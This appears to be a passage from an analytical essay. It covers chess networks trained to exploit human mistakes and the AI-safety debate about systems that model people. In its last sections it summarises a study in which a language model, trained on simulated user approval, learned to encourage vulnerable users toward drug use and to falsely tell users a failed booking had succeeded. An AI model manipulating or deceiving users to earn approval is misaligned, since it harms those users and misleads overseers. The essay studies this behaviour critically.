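The weakened engines should score as well as the imitators and lose about as much through their mistakes, so that the two sets of opponents differ mainly in where they make them. Several kinds of weakened engine would be best, since a single one could have peculiar faults.

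All three networks would then use the same search against the same opponents, including real people, and imitators and weakened engines they hadn't met in training. Lichess could assign a network at random to each person who starts a game. If the human-tuned network were 50 Elo points better against people than the other tuned network, about 760 games with each would usually be enough to show it. The queen-odds bot has already played hundreds of times as many games.

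| Outcome | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Both tuned networks do equally well against people | They learned general technique for the side with less material |
| The human-tuned network is better against people but not against engines | It learned something specific to human mistakes |
| The human-tuned network is better against imitators but not against people | It learned defects of the imitators |

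Probes could then show what the difference consists of. The researchers would need pairs of positions that are equally difficult for weakened engines but that people get wrong at very different rates. If a probe can tell such positions apart in the human-tuned network but not in the other two, training has added information about people. The researchers could then change that information inside the network. If Leela still sets the same traps, the network contains the information but doesn't use it.

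I suspect the human-tuned network would pass this test as a predictor of mistakes but fail any test for tiredness or frustration, because the opponents it trained against don't get tired or frustrated. Testing for hidden traits would require a fourth network with a memory and the clock as an input, trained against imitators whose strength varied and sometimes dropped during a game. It would also help to test whether anything the network learned can be used to predict the same people in another game. A real model of tiredness learned from chess should also be useful in Go, unlike a list of commonly overlooked knight moves.

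### The case for AI without human models

The same question comes up on a much larger scale in AI safety, where some researchers argue that developers should look for ways to build highly capable AI systems without human models, meaning learned representations of what people want, approve of or will do.

One argument is that expert approval becomes much weaker evidence of good work when an AI system has learned what experts like. Suppose a system designs plans for a city's transport network and experts review them. Half of the plans are good, and the experts approve 95% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved plan is then good about 90% of the time. If the system shapes its plans to suit the experts, the bad ones will be more convincing. If the experts approve 80% of those, an approved plan is good only 54% of the time, even though the experts are no worse at their job.

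Another argument is that errors become more dangerous when a system contains information about people. OpenAI once had a bug that reversed the sign of the reward while a language model was learning from human ratings. The same bug reversed a term meant to keep the text natural, so the writing stayed fluent. Raters had instructions to give sexually explicit passages very low scores, and the model learned to write nothing else. A similar bug in a system that only proved theorems would have produced bad proofs.

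The researchers also worry that predicting people is close to manipulating them, because a system that knows which mistakes people make can choose actions that exploit them. Odds chess suggests that going from one to the other takes little extra training. Maia needed millions of human games to learn to imitate people. Once a good imitation and a strong chess network both existed, training the strong network to exploit human mistakes took only about 100,000 to 500,000 more games, all played by programs.

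A proposal known as STEM AI would apply the general idea by training a powerful system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Developers would use tools for inspecting the system's internals to make sure it wasn't reasoning about anything else. The system might design new materials or prove theorems without learning how to persuade anyone.

STEM AI faces serious objections. To be useful outside scientific and technical problems, a system needs a great deal of information about what people want, and a system with that information has a model of people. STEM AI would be little help with persuasion, management or policy, and it couldn't easily help researchers align other AI systems with human values. Developers who accepted these limits might lose out to competitors who didn't, so the strategy probably requires strong coordination or a developer with a large lead.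 Even its supporters concede that information about people can reach the system, because people choose the problems and write the data.

Critics also doubt that prediction is so close to manipulation. A police department could train a simple statistical model to predict which crimes its detectives will solve, and nobody would worry that the model would use those predictions to commit a crime. That seems right, but whether a model manipulates people depends at least as much on what its training rewards as on what it knows about them. The police model only makes predictions, while an odds network also chooses moves, and its training rewards the moves that gain most from the mistakes it predicts.

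### When the domain is narrow but the opponent is a person

Chess's subject matter would make it an ideal domain for an AI system without models of humans, since the board has no faces, words or politics. AlphaZero learned from the rules and games against itself, so information about people could reach it only through the choice of game and the design of the program.

An odds network plays the same game with the same pieces, yet it has learned from its training opponent where people go wrong. So restricting a system to a technical subject is not enough to keep it from learning a model of people, and developers also have to consider who or what determines its reward. Knowing about people doesn't help a system that proves theorems for an automatic proof checker. If human graders score the proofs instead, training can reward arguments that merely look convincing, and the system can then benefit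 from learning where graders go wrong, much as Leela does with its opponents.

The narrow domain still provides some protection. A chess engine can act on a person only by moving pieces, and what it has learned about overlooked moves does not help it write a persuasive message. The adversary networks that steered people's choices between two squares had a similarly small range of actions. These programs show that optimisation against people finds weaknesses within whatever channel it has. They are poor evidence that it would produce an understanding of people that carries over to other channels, and the information estimate is a reason to doubt that it would do so in systems that start from nothing and learn only from wins and losses.

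Language models have already learned a great deal about people from text, so further training only has to reinforce the uses of that knowledge that earn reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get approval from simulated users. In one setting, users talked about harmful temptations, such as drug use. Some approved when the model encouraged them to give in, and others approved when it gave sensible advice. The model learned to encourage the first group and advise the second, even when the first group made up only 2% of users.

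In another setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

Every condition favoured learning about the individual more than in odds chess. The model could read what users wrote about themselves, influence them with words, and draw on the broad knowledge of people it started with. But the users were also language models, and the researchers had the vulnerable users' background descriptions imply that they were gullible or overdependent, which made them much easier to recognise than most real people would be. As with Maia, a program that learns to exploit imitations of people may be exploiting features that people don't share.

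When the trained model was also allowed to write out its reasoning in private, some passages were consistent with deliberate manipulation, but more often the model gave reasons why the harmful answer was good for the user. It had learned which answers to give to which users, but may not have represented this as manipulation. Similarly, an odds network can set a trap without representing why people fall for it.

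Mixing safety training into the approval training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using a second language model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but in some cases the model then learned subtler forms of manipulation, presumably because the second model had not filtered them out.
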